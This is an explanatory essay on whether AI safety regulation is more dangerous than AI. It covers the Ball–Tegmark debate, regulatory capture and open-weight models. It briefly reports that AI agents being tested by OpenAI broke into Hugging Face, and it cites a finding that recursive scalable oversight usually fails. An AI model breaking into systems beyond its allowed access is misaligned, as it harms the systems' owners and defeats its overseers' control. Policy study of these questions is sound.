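# The claim that AI regulation is more dangerous than AI

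## What the claim says and what it is compared with

Many opponents of strong safety rules for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) argue that the rules would do more harm than the technology. They are answering researchers, campaigners and some company heads who think AI could kill everyone or take control of the world, and who want binding law to prevent it. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, made the argument to Max Tegmark in November 2025 in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, an episode of Liron Shapira's podcast. Tegmark, an MIT professor, campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans at every mental task. Ball warned that under a ban only a "specially sanctioned group" could go on building the technology, and that group would have a monopoly.

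Ball is a skeptic. Skeptics doubt that AI threatens human survival, or doubt that regulation would reduce the threat, and they oppose strong safety rules. Tegmark is a safety advocate who believes advanced AI could cause catastrophe and wants binding rules to prevent it. They disagree about existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. That definition includes permanent tyranny, so a skeptic can argue that a safety law could itself be an existential risk.

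### Three versions of the claim

"Regulation is more dangerous than AI" can mean at least three things, and Ball argued for all of them in the same conversation.

The mildest version is that a given rule costs more than it saves. Someone who holds this cost version can grant that the rule makes AI somewhat safer, but still object to the money and staff time spent on compliance and to the benefits that arrive late or never. If the skeptics are right, the delayed and lost benefits are much the larger cost. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) expects AI to give every child a tutor and to speed up the discovery of medicines, and for someone with those expectations a delay of even a year or two looks like a great loss. An economist testing the cost version would want figures for compliance, for the benefits forgone and for the amount of risk that the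 rule removes. The risk figure is the hardest to estimate, since nobody can count extinctions that did not happen.

A rule might also backfire and leave AI less safe than before. Ball thinks it "very possible" that an approval agency for AI would do this. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit with a podcast on AI, that attempts to govern AI may lock society into a poor arrangement and so bring about the world that nobody wanted. Anyone making this version of the claim has to show how the rule would increase risk. Ball suggested that researchers find out whether a powerful system is safe partly by building it and testing it under constraint, so a ban on building also stops much of the testing.

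Cost figures don't show whether a rule backfires, because a rule can work or backfire whatever it costs. It would be better to compare accident rates, or the amount of safety research, before and after an industry came under such a rule. Ball's main example was the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). He argued that its large clinical trials are poorly suited to personalized treatments. But the harm in that example is that patients don't get treatments, so it supports the cost version of the claim more than the backfire version.

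The most ambitious version holds that the powers a government needs to enforce the rule are an existential risk. Tyranny is Ball's greatest fear about AI, ahead of defeat by China, and he believes that licensing, among other regimes, would make it substantially more likely. The evidence for this version has to be about states: how much surveillance and force the rule would take, how often governments give back exceptional powers, and whether AI could make a tyranny so stable that it never ends. The last condition is hard to meet. If an official abuses a licensing power for five years, the damage is real, but a society can recover from it, so it counts among the ordinary harms of regulation.

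### Comparing the two dangers

Debaters state their view of the danger from AI as a p(doom), their personal judgment of the probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable disaster. Ball told Shapira his was about 0.01% (Shapira repeated it as 0.1%). Tegmark said his was "definitely over 90%".

Ball and Tegmark were estimating the chances of different events. Shapira had asked what would happen without further regulation, and counted as doom anything on the scale of extinction, such as the death of half of humanity. Tegmark asked whether a permanent *1984* would count too. Ball then gave 0.01% as the chance that AI systems take over the world and kill large numbers of people, which excludes the tyranny he fears most. Tegmark gave 90% as the chance that humans lose control if companies may legally launch superintelligence without an agency's approval. He relied on a calculation he had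 made with three MIT students about recursive scalable oversight, a proposal in which AI systems help humans to supervise more capable ones, in steps. In their most optimistic scenario, it failed 92% of the time. Agreeing on definitions would not close the gap between Ball's and Tegmark's estimates.

There is also a problem with the slogan itself. It sets the whole danger of regulation against the whole danger of AI, while a legislator has to decide whether one particular rule improves matters. Write $p_0$ for the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI if the law stays as it is, $p_1$ for the same chance with the new rule in force, and $q$ for the chance that the rule itself leads to permanent tyranny. Then:

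- the backfire version is true of the rule if $p_1 > p_0$;
- the tyranny version is true if $q > p_0 - p_1$, so that the rule adds more existential risk than it removes;
- the cost version can be true even with $p_1$ below $p_0$ and $q$ at zero, provided that the ordinary costs exceed the value of the reduction.

Suppose $p_0$ is 10%. A rule that carries a 2% chance of permanent tyranny is a bad choice if it lowers $p_0$ only to 9%, even though 2% is much less than 10%, but a good one if it lowers $p_0$ to 1%. So a skeptic need only show that regulation is more dangerous than the part of AI risk it removes, which is a weaker claim than the slogan. At Ball's p(doom), even a perfect rule removes only one chance in ten thousand, which a very small $q$ would offset.

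This arithmetic treats extinction and permanent tyranny as equally bad, but not everyone agrees. George Hotz, a programmer famous for unlocking the iPhone, said in a 2023 debate that he would rather die than live under the tyranny he thinks a coordinated halt to AI would require, so he would give $q$ more weight.

The value of $p_0$ also depends on what existing law can do, since some law usually applies even without a new rule. Ball points out that American courts can already hold an AI company liable for reckless conduct that causes physical harm. He also favours controls at physical chokepoints, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA so that nobody can order the parts of a pathogen. Tegmark answered that no safety standard would stop a company from releasing a superintelligence tomorrow, and asked whom the company would pay if everyone were dead. Ball, who generally prefers liability,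 conceded part of this. If someone used a model to start a pandemic that did a hundred trillion dollars of damage, he said, the victims would bankrupt the developer and still go mostly uncompensated, so liability alone covers the worst cases poorly.

### What people mean by regulation

The proposals in these debates range from requiring a published document to imposing a worldwide ban. Several depend on two technical ideas, training compute and open weights.

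A model such as the one behind ChatGPT consists of parameters, billions of numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers by training, in which a computer works through a huge body of text and adjusts the parameters a little at a time. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic in this process. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about

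$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Lawmakers like to use training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, and because very large amounts require warehouses full of specialized chips, which are hard to hide. A compute threshold is an amount above which a model or its developer is subject to a rule. A compute cap is stricter because nobody may train above it. Both rely on compute, which measures size rather than danger. One of the systems that worried Ball was a model of genetic sequences that could simulate the evolution of more virulent viruses, and such a model need not be especially large.

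Some developers keep a model's parameters, also known as weights, on their own servers and sell access, so they can correct the model, refuse a customer or withdraw the product. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machine and modify it. Training it further produces a derivative model, which may behave quite differently from the original. The developer cannot recall any of these copies, so a rule that assumes the developer stays in control of its model is awkward to apply to open weights.

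The main kinds of rule, from lightest to heaviest, are these.

| Rule | What it involves | What enforcement takes |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure law | Developers publish safety plans and report incidents | An office that reads the reports and can fine a developer |
| Liability | Developers pay for harm that their models cause | Courts, and a developer with enough money to pay |
| Audits | Outside experts check models and safety claims | Access to the models and to company records |
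| Licensing regime | An authority approves a model before training or release | An agency with expert staff and the power to refuse |
| Compute cap | Nobody trains a model above a set number of FLOP | Knowledge of who owns large stocks of chips and how they use them |
| International ban | Governments jointly forbid a kind of AI | A treaty, inspections, and some way to deal with countries that refuse |

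Ball's warning about a monopoly applies to the rules at the bottom of this table, because a sanctioned group can be the only builder only if some rule stops everyone else. A disclosure law doesn't do this, since a company that publishes its plan and reports its accidents can release what it likes. The tyranny version is also stronger further down the table, because the state's need to know and to intervene, shown in the right-hand column, grows with each row. Ball's own positions follow this pattern to some degree. He opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and supported its successor SB 53, a disclosure law, in 2025, though the progress of AI models in between had also impressed him. He told Tegmark that he might accept requiring companies to give guarantees about how their models perform in tests, depending on the details.

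Skeptics can argue that an objection to a world ban also applies to a disclosure law, because light rules grow and an office that begins by reading reports will end up granting permissions. Ball doubts that a general AI regulator would stay narrow under democratic politics. This may well be right, but it is a further claim about how agencies develop, and it needs its own evidence before an objection to a world ban can count against a disclosure law.

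Safety advocates also shift between the rows. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and strong public support for it. When Ball objected that a statute would have to define superintelligence, Tegmark replied that no definition was needed, because companies could demonstrate to independent experts that their systems meet safety standards, as drug makers do. Ball pointed out that this is a licensing regime. Other advocates do want the policies in the bottom rows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, explains his plan for delaying superintelligence in a conversation that appears in Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. David Krueger, who helped establish the UK's AI Safety Institute,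 goes further. In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, he told Henri Mattila that he wants enforceable international limits on what AI can do, and suggested that the most robust way to end the race is to stop making advanced AI chips.

### The predicted harms and the usual replies

Skeptics predict that AI regulation would cause four harms. The largest firms would shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals (regulatory capture). Developers would stop releasing open-weight models because they cannot take responsibility for what others do with the copies. Governments would gain authoritarian control over computing to enforce limits on it. And China, or whichever developers care least about safety, would overtake those who follow the rules. Andreessen's 2023 programme, as summarized in The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, already addressed three of these harms by calling for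 no government-protected cartel, no barriers to open-source AI, and Western rather than Chinese dominance.

Safety advocates usually give one of three replies. The first is that lawmakers can set thresholds so high that the rules reach only the frontier developers, the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The second is that some concentration risk, the danger that very few companies, officials or states end up controlling powerful AI, is worth accepting if the alternative is dangerous systems in many hands. The third is that even large regulatory costs are small next to extinction. This last reply is strongest against the cost version of the claim and much weaker against the tyranny version, where the predicted harm, like extinction, is permanent.

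### Where the argument recurs

The same claim has come up in essays and staged debates since 2023, often with the same people.

- 6 June 2023: Andreessen publishes his essay, with its warning that AI rules will create a cartel of government-approved vendors.
- 28 June 2023: Sam Harris (2023), in *Debating the Future of AI*, talks with Andreessen on his podcast, with regulation among the topics.
- August 2023: Hotz debates Connor Leahy, head of the AI safety company Conjecture, and says that he fears a small group with a superintelligence more than superintelligence itself.
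- 3 February 2024: Leahy meets Guillaume Verdon, who founded the "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) movement under the name Beff Jezos and who warns of over-legislation and centralized control in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024).
- 21 November 2025: Tegmark and Ball argue over a ban in Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025).
- 1 April 2026, by the listing on TuneIn: Kokotajlo and Ball discuss whether government should step in or leave AI to the market, and then make the best case for each other's views, in a format that Liv Boeree (2026), in *Anti-Debate*, describes as experimental.

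Verdon has also debated Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, on a show from Andreessen's firm. Buterin's position, "d/acc", is harder to place than most because he shares a fear with each side of the argument. He wants to accelerate more carefully because he worries about both loss of control and concentration of power.

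## Regulatory capture: how safety rules could favour the largest firms

Andreessen was predicting regulatory capture when he warned of a cartel of government-approved AI vendors. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry, or part of it, comes to shape regulation for its own benefit. The prediction doesn't depend on how dangerous AI is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at 20% can still expect Google and OpenAI to benefit from the rules.

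### How capture works

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of regulatory capture in 1971. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can do things for a company that it can't do for itself, above all keep competitors out. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let any new trunk airline start since the board was created in 1938.

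Voters put up with regulatory capture because few of them notice it. Suppose a rule moves $300 million a year from 300 million consumers to three companies. Each consumer loses a dollar and each company gains $100 million, so only the companies hire lobbyists. Dickinson takes this reasoning from the economist Mancur Olson and expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules meant to restrain them.

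A company can also gain from a rule that it has to follow. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. If the rule costs a large company a little and its smaller competitors a lot, some of the competitors leave the market and the large company gains their customers.

Regulators also depend on the industry for expertise, because their staff rarely understand a new technology as well as the people building it. Those people can choose what to tell them. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 interview study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, a former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, and compared this to arguing with the military about its own statistics. Another interviewee expected the industry to compete to hire whoever writes the first AI rules in Congress, which gives those staffers a reason not to antagonise it.

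Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 why rules of this kind can also be popular. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers liked these laws because their legal competitors lost a day's trade. Politicians got a respectable argument from the Baptists and behind-the-scenes support from the bootleggers.

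Andreessen applied this idea to AI in his 2023 essay. His Baptists are the people who sincerely fear the technology, and his bootleggers are the chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out competitors. He argued that the bootleggers usually get what they want, and gave the example of American banking after 2008, when reforms aimed at banks that were "too big to fail" left the biggest banks bigger. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also describes AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

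Yandle's theory is about why a coalition succeeds, not whether the Baptists are right about drink or AI. Opponents of AI rules also form a similar coalition of sincere believers in open software and investors in AI startups, including Andreessen's own firm. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some accusations of capture because they seem to serve the accuser's business interests, and cite Andreessen's essay as an example.

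### What a fixed cost does to firms of different sizes

Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $2 million a year in audits, lawyers and testing staff. That is 20% of revenue for a firm that takes in $10 million a year, but 0.01% for one that takes in $20 billion. If the smaller firm had been making a 15% profit, it would now lose $500,000 a year and would probably close or sell itself.

The large firm may gain more than it spends. If it keeps 25 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it recovers the $2 million by taking $8 million in sales from the competitors that leave, which is less than the revenue of one such competitor.

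Now exempt every firm with revenue below $500 million.

| Yearly revenue | Share spent on compliance, no exemption | Share spent on compliance, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0% |
| $499 million | 0.4% | 0% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The smallest firm that pays anything now carries 40 times the large firm's relative burden instead of 2,000 times. The large firm loses most of its reason to lobby for the law, because the law no longer drives small competitors out. It might still want to hurt firms nearer its own size. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that a large company may try to turn its existing practices into law, so that it avoids further investment while its competitors have to match those practices.

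The exemption can also discourage firms from growing past the revenue threshold. A firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on the full $2 million compliance cost but earns only $500,000 in extra profit, leaving it $1.5 million worse off. To recover the cost, a firm needs extra revenue of $C/m$, where $C$ is the compliance cost and $m$ is the profit on each extra dollar of sales. Here that is $8 million, which a firm that doubles its revenue every year would add in about eight days. But if compliance cost $50 million, the firm would need an extra $200 million, and its managers might well hold back sales or split the company in two. The incentive to stay small is therefore weak under a cheap disclosure law but could be serious under a licensing regime. Legislators can reduce it by phasing in the duties as revenue rises.

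The example also leaves out delay. A six-month wait for an agency's approval is an inconvenience for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it may bankrupt a startup that depends on its investors' money.

An exemption can also shrink over time. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that the most advanced models soon become ordinary, so a threshold that applies only to frontier models now will apply to far more models in a few years, including those of small firms that may be unable to comply.

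### Tegmark's "FDA for AI"

In the debate Shapira hosted, Tegmark proposed a licensing agency, an "FDA for AI", of the kind that would be at risk of capture under Stigler's theory. Its experts would have no money at stake, and a company might have to show them that its system won't teach terrorists to make biological weapons or, if the system is very powerful, that it will stay under control. Tegmark wanted the agency to set the level of safety and let companies choose how to meet it. He compared this to nuclear power, where he said a company can use any design but must calculate, before it starts building, that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

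Ball doubted the comparison with aviation. He said aviation regulators ask for positive statements about a plane's parts, for instance that the turbine blades have a certain chemistry and that the company making them has a risk officer. They don't ask for proof that the plane will never crash. Equivalent statements are hard to specify for a system that can be put to almost any use. An agency that tried to cover all those uses would need very broad authority, which Ball thought would lead to regulatory capture.

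Ball argued that AI will threaten many established businesses and occupations because it works well, and that if an approval agency exists, the people who stand to lose will use it "as a cudgel" against technology that benefits everyone else. They might, for example, get it to require that a model cause no job losses. In his 2025 paper, he names education, health care, finance, law and media among the professions with a motive to do this.

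Ball illustrated the point with two imaginary panels. On the first, the nine justices of the Supreme Court vote in public on whether a new model is likely to take over the world. Ball would oppose a law creating this panel, but he wouldn't worry about the result, because he expected all nine to clear a model such as a future GPT-7. On the second, union representatives and other interested parties decide whether the model is good for the economy, whether it could destroy jobs and whether it could be dangerous. That panel might block GPT-7 even if the model would do a great deal of good. Ball asked Tegmark whether he thought this failure was a real possibility.

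"I totally agree," Tegmark said. He added that the people who had signed his institute's call for a prohibition had very different motives. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders saw superintelligence as an affront to human dignity. But Tegmark said that whether to have safety standards is a separate question from what to put in them. He would be happy to start with one light requirement, a good quantitative case that a system won't overthrow the US government.

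This answers Ball's objection while the agency is new. A union or a bar association can make little use of a statute that contains only one question, and American courts do overturn decisions that go beyond an agency's statute. But Ball was worried that Congress would later come under pressure to add more questions, and Tegmark's list of signatories is some evidence that it would.

Tegmark made a stronger point when he asked whether Ball would close the FDA. Ball said that it needed profound reform, and he blamed its faults partly on interests that have grown up around the current system, including the people who run clinical trials. But he would keep the agency, even though he had used it to show how entrenched interests take hold. This suggests that capture can be tolerable if the danger is large enough. Ball replied that nobody has shown such a danger from AI, and that computers and the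 internet did very well without such an agency.

Tegmark also argued that an approval agency would change what companies compete over. He guessed that the leading AI companies spend about 1% of their budgets on safety. Drug companies spend much more on trials and safety, he said, because the first to meet the standard makes a fortune. He called the absence of AI standards "the most spectacular corporate welfare", since makers of other dangerous products have to show that their products are safe.

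Andreessen fears an agency that protects the largest AI companies from startups, while Ball fears one that protects lawyers and teachers from AI, at the expense of large and small AI companies alike. Ball considers both dangers and proposes replacing a single agency with several competing private bodies, so that an interest group has no single office to take over. These bodies, authorized by government, would certify developers who choose to join, and certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over what customers do with their models. Developers might pick the most lenient certifier, much as banks before 2008 could shop around for favourable credit ratings. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but nobody knows yet whether they would work.

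### Evidence from European privacy law

The best measurements of how a broad technology law affects competition come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a law on personal data that took effect in May 2018. Two groups of economists studied its effect on web technology vendors, which supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which technology vendors more than 27,000 leading websites used before and after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect. Within a week, the websites had cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They dropped small vendors more readily than large ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, and much of the gain went to vendors owned by Google and Facebook. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data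 Governance* (Peukert and colleagues, 2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after. Every vendor in the study lost business, but Google lost relatively less than the rest and gained market share in advertising and analytics.

The two groups found the same pattern in different data, so the short-run effect is fairly secure, but it may not last. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that the overall rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018, although it persisted in advertising, the category regulators examined most closely.

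It is unclear how far this carries over to AI, because the GDPR applies to almost any organization that handles personal data, while a law for frontier developers reaches a handful of companies. But the concentration probably had less to do with fixed compliance costs than with how websites chose suppliers. Each supplier was a legal risk, and a famous company with a large legal department looked safer. A hospital or bank choosing an AI model might reason the same way. Exempting small developers would not help them win such customers, and could hurt them if customers came to prefer developers that had passed an audit.

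The big American platforms lobbied against much of the GDPR, and Google and Facebook did not capture it. A law can favour the largest firms even if none of them wanted it, so a company's lobbying position is a poor guide to whether it will benefit.

### What the companies have asked for

Skeptics who fear a cartel often cite Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a market leader who asked for licensing. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured a new agency that could grant and revoke licences for AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. He also said that the rules should not burden smaller companies and open-source projects below that scale.

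OpenAI's later conduct doesn't look much like a campaign for a licensing barrier. *TIME* reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied EU officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. Wei and colleagues observed that many companies support regulation much less in private than in public. Perhaps Altman changed his mind, or perhaps asking for regulation was good publicity while no law was imminent. Either way, he had dropped the licensing idea by the time OpenAI had a large business to protect.

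In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and that it was chiefly to blame for a wave of state laws that was harming startups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company has no interest in harming startups, because they are among its most important customers, and that SB 53, the California law it had supported, exempts smaller developers. The point about customers is fair for startups that build products on Claude, but much weaker for startups that hope to compete with it. The exemption is the better defence, because a law that doesn't apply to small rivals cannot directly raise their costs. The exemption still leaves open whether Anthropic hoped to burden rivals of its own size, several of which had published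 less about their safety practices.

By September 2026 OpenAI was asking for rules again, this time mandatory federal ones. A large developer may want a national law because it believes in the law, because it prefers one set of rules to fifty, or because it hopes Congress will override stricter state laws. It may have several of these reasons at once, and the request alone doesn't show which.

Political spending is more informative, because it costs the companies something. Much of it goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports pledges of tens of millions of dollars from Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg to promote industry-friendly policies. Leading the Future, the super PAC that Andreessen's firm and Brockman back,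 announced more than $100 million in commitments in August 2025, ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. By contrast, Anthropic announced a $20 million donation in February 2026 to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

If the largest firms saw strict rules as a way to shut out competitors, most of this money should be on Anthropic's side, but much more of it is on the other side. This counts against the idea that incumbents are the main force behind safety legislation. The sums don't show what Anthropic wants, though, and a company that fights a law may still learn to exploit it once it has passed.

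### Capture by preventing rules

Critics of the industry reply to Andreessen that companies can capture policy by keeping it weak or stopping it. Third Bit's *Regulatory Capture* (2026) uses the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling in the United States, as its textbook example. The oil companies wanted lax inspections, and the agency's staff accepted meals, gifts and in some cases illegal payments from them and rubber-stamped inspection reports. The Obama administration abolished the agency after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, killing eleven workers.

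In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews about the dangers experts expected in AI policy. The interviewees were congressional staff, academics and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. Nobody they contacted worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three mentioned attempts to use AI policy against competitors, and two of those played the idea down. One said that AI companies had not yet commercialized their products successfully enough to want regulation that kept competitors out, a reason that is much less convincing now. The other said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs billions of dollars, because cost already keeps small firms out. That argument still applies to frontier models, but not to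 the smaller models that many firms train.

The interviewees named these channels of influence most often:

- agenda-setting, such as presenting regulation as a gift to China or getting legislators to discuss one kind of harm and ignore another (15 of 17 interviews);
- direct advocacy, including private meetings and dinners (13);
- funding and collaboration that bring academic researchers closer to the industry (10);
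- withholding or selecting information (9).

The seventeen interviews record opinion, and interviewees who work in advocacy groups may be inclined to expect industry influence to weaken rules. Lobbying figures that Wei and colleagues collected support the interviewees on the scale of that influence, since industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Even so, most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues define capture as industry influence that produces an outcome against the public interest, so lobbying that fails, or that leads to a good law, doesn't count.

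One interviewee described companies trying to move legal duties from the developers of general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models that arrangement mathematically. A creator builds a general-purpose system, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use. If the regulator sets a weak minimum safety standard for the specialist alone, the final product can be less safe than with no regulation at all. The likely reason is that the creator knows the specialist must meet the minimum anyway and does less safety work itself. Suitable standards for both make the product safer than no regulation or rules for only one of them. The model is an idealized game, but it gives a specific mechanism for the skeptics' claim that regulation can backfire, in this case because the rule is too weak.

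Safety research can help companies delay regulation. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that when companies develop tests and alignment techniques, they also draw regulators towards voluntary standards that the companies control. Companies can then cite the immaturity of the tests as a reason to wait, as Anthropic did in its 2024 response to SB 1047 and OpenAI did in a 2023 submission. Yew and Judge don't claim that the techniques fail to make AI safer or that the companies are insincere, and they don't measure how often legislatures gave way. The companies were right that the science of testing was immature, though saying so also served their interests.

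Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, most often accompanied by the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The count depends heavily on their definition, which includes contentious readings of copyright and privacy law as well as lobbying, and they say it does not measure how much capture occurs.

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined whether companies overwhelm agencies with technical information in their written comments on proposed policies. The team analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information, and found that at equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. If citations are a fair measure of information, the industry's advantage in information doesn't show up in public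 comments. It may operate in the private meetings that Wei and colleagues' interviewees described, which leave much less evidence for researchers to count.

All this is good evidence that companies try to influence AI policy and mostly push for less regulation, but it only partly answers the skeptics. If companies can influence Congress, they can probably influence an agency too, and they have more to gain from influencing one that can refuse a licence than one that only reads reports. Dickinson, who opposes new technology statutes, cites Thomas Metcalf's 2025 argument that AI is especially prone to capture, but a critic of the industry could use the same argument to support a stronger and better-protected regulator.

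Wei and colleagues take the second course. They recommend that governments and civil society groups build their own technical expertise, that researchers have funding independent of the industry, and that officials face stricter ethics and transparency rules. A regulator that can test a model itself has less need to rely on the developer's claims about it. These measures would not stop a bar association or a teachers' union from lobbying the same regulator, so they do little to answer Ball's objection.

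## Open models: how safety rules could suppress them

A developer that publishes its model's weights may be unable to obey some safety rules, whatever its size and however much it spends, and an exemption for small firms doesn't solve that problem. Suppose a law requires developers to cut off customers who use a model for fraud. A company that runs its model on its own servers can comply by closing the fraudster's account, but a company that has published the weights can't stop him from running a copy at home. It also can't see what he does with the copy. If it discovers a dangerous fault, it can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it.

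### Three routes to suppression

Lawmakers could discourage open release without ever mentioning it, by making the original developer pay for harm that strangers do with derivative models. Suppose people make 10,000 derivatives of a model, and each has one chance in 100,000 per year of contributing to a disaster that costs \$500 million. The developer's expected bill is

$$10{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times \$500 \text{ million} = \$50 \text{ million a year},$$

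for copies that bring in no revenue. A closed developer with the same exposure can charge for access, screen its customers and block the riskiest uses. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, concluded in April 2024 that under such liability nobody could create general-purpose tools "except by big businesses with well funded legal teams", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his weblog.

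How much this matters depends on the standard of liability. Under strict liability, the developer owes the full \$50 million however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it skipped precautions a careful developer would have taken, so one that tests thoroughly before release might owe very little. California's SB 1047 led to a long argument over how strict the standard should be.

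Other duties assume that the developer still controls the model. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. House members responded with a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would turn California's and New York's disclosure laws into a federal law and add an emergency shutdown power, as the blogger thezvi explains in *AI #179 Part 2*. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors was rewriting it that month.

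The effect of a shutdown power on open models depends on which copies the developer must be able to switch off. An open developer can comply with a rule that covers only the copies it runs itself, though everyone else's copies will keep running. A rule that covers every copy amounts to a ban on open weights, because no open developer can comply with it. One compromise is to apply the broader rule only to models that show dangerous abilities in tests before release.

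Rules can also affect open models through the companies that host the files and the cloud providers that rent computers to many developers and users. If a host had to vouch for every model its users upload, it would probably refuse entire categories of them, since it earns little from any single upload and could pay heavily for a mistake.

A recent American export control, though not a safety law, shows how much a government could slow open-model developers by regulating cloud computing. Since 19 November 2026, a Commerce Department rule has covered certain overseas data centres that remotely provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) describes the likely effect on Zhipu and Moonshot, which develop two of the leading families of open models. One source expected the rule to delay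 Zhipu's GLM-5.5, already late, into 2027. Another said Moonshot's major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if it lost all its overseas computing. Both sources are anonymous, and the rule applies equally to closed models. But a government could use the same kind of rule for safety reasons, slowing a developer in another country by regulating data centres in a third.

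### The skeptics' case for openness

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) worries mainly about monopoly. His premise is that nobody can make a general-purpose tool incapable of harm, whether it is an AI model, a pen or a computer, so a regulator who insists on safe models will confine the public to a restricted service such as ChatGPT while a few companies keep the full model. If AI becomes extremely powerful, he argues, these companies could become more powerful than any state, and people who want that power will bribe, steal or seek office to get it.

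This argument gets stronger the more powerful one expects AI to become, so safety advocates can't dismiss it by pointing to the high stakes. Its weak point is the assumption that publishing a model's weights would spread the power. A company with a hundred thousand chips can run far more copies of an open model than a household can, and can train the next one. But open models do shorten the public's lag behind the leading companies. In August 2025 the research group Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year (listed on its *Open-weight models* page).

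Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has the same fear about culture. He expects people to get most of their information through AI assistants, and doesn't want a handful of companies to decide what those assistants say.

Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's firm, told the Senate in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era* (2023) that prohibiting or inhibiting open-source AI would reduce security, help large companies shape the rules in their favor, and shut out academics who can't afford to train large models themselves. His security argument comes from ordinary software, where thousands of outsiders read the code and report its flaws. A model's weights are much harder to read than code, and nobody can search several hundred billion numbers for the ones that make the model help a criminal. Researchers can still explain only parts of what large models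 do, so Casado was wrong to say that the industry had recently solved this "black box" problem.

His point about research is much better. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, acknowledges in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights. AISI also provides evidence on competition. On tasks that both models always solved, it paid $15.17 per task for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and estimated a cost of $6.12 for Zhipu's open GLM-5.2.

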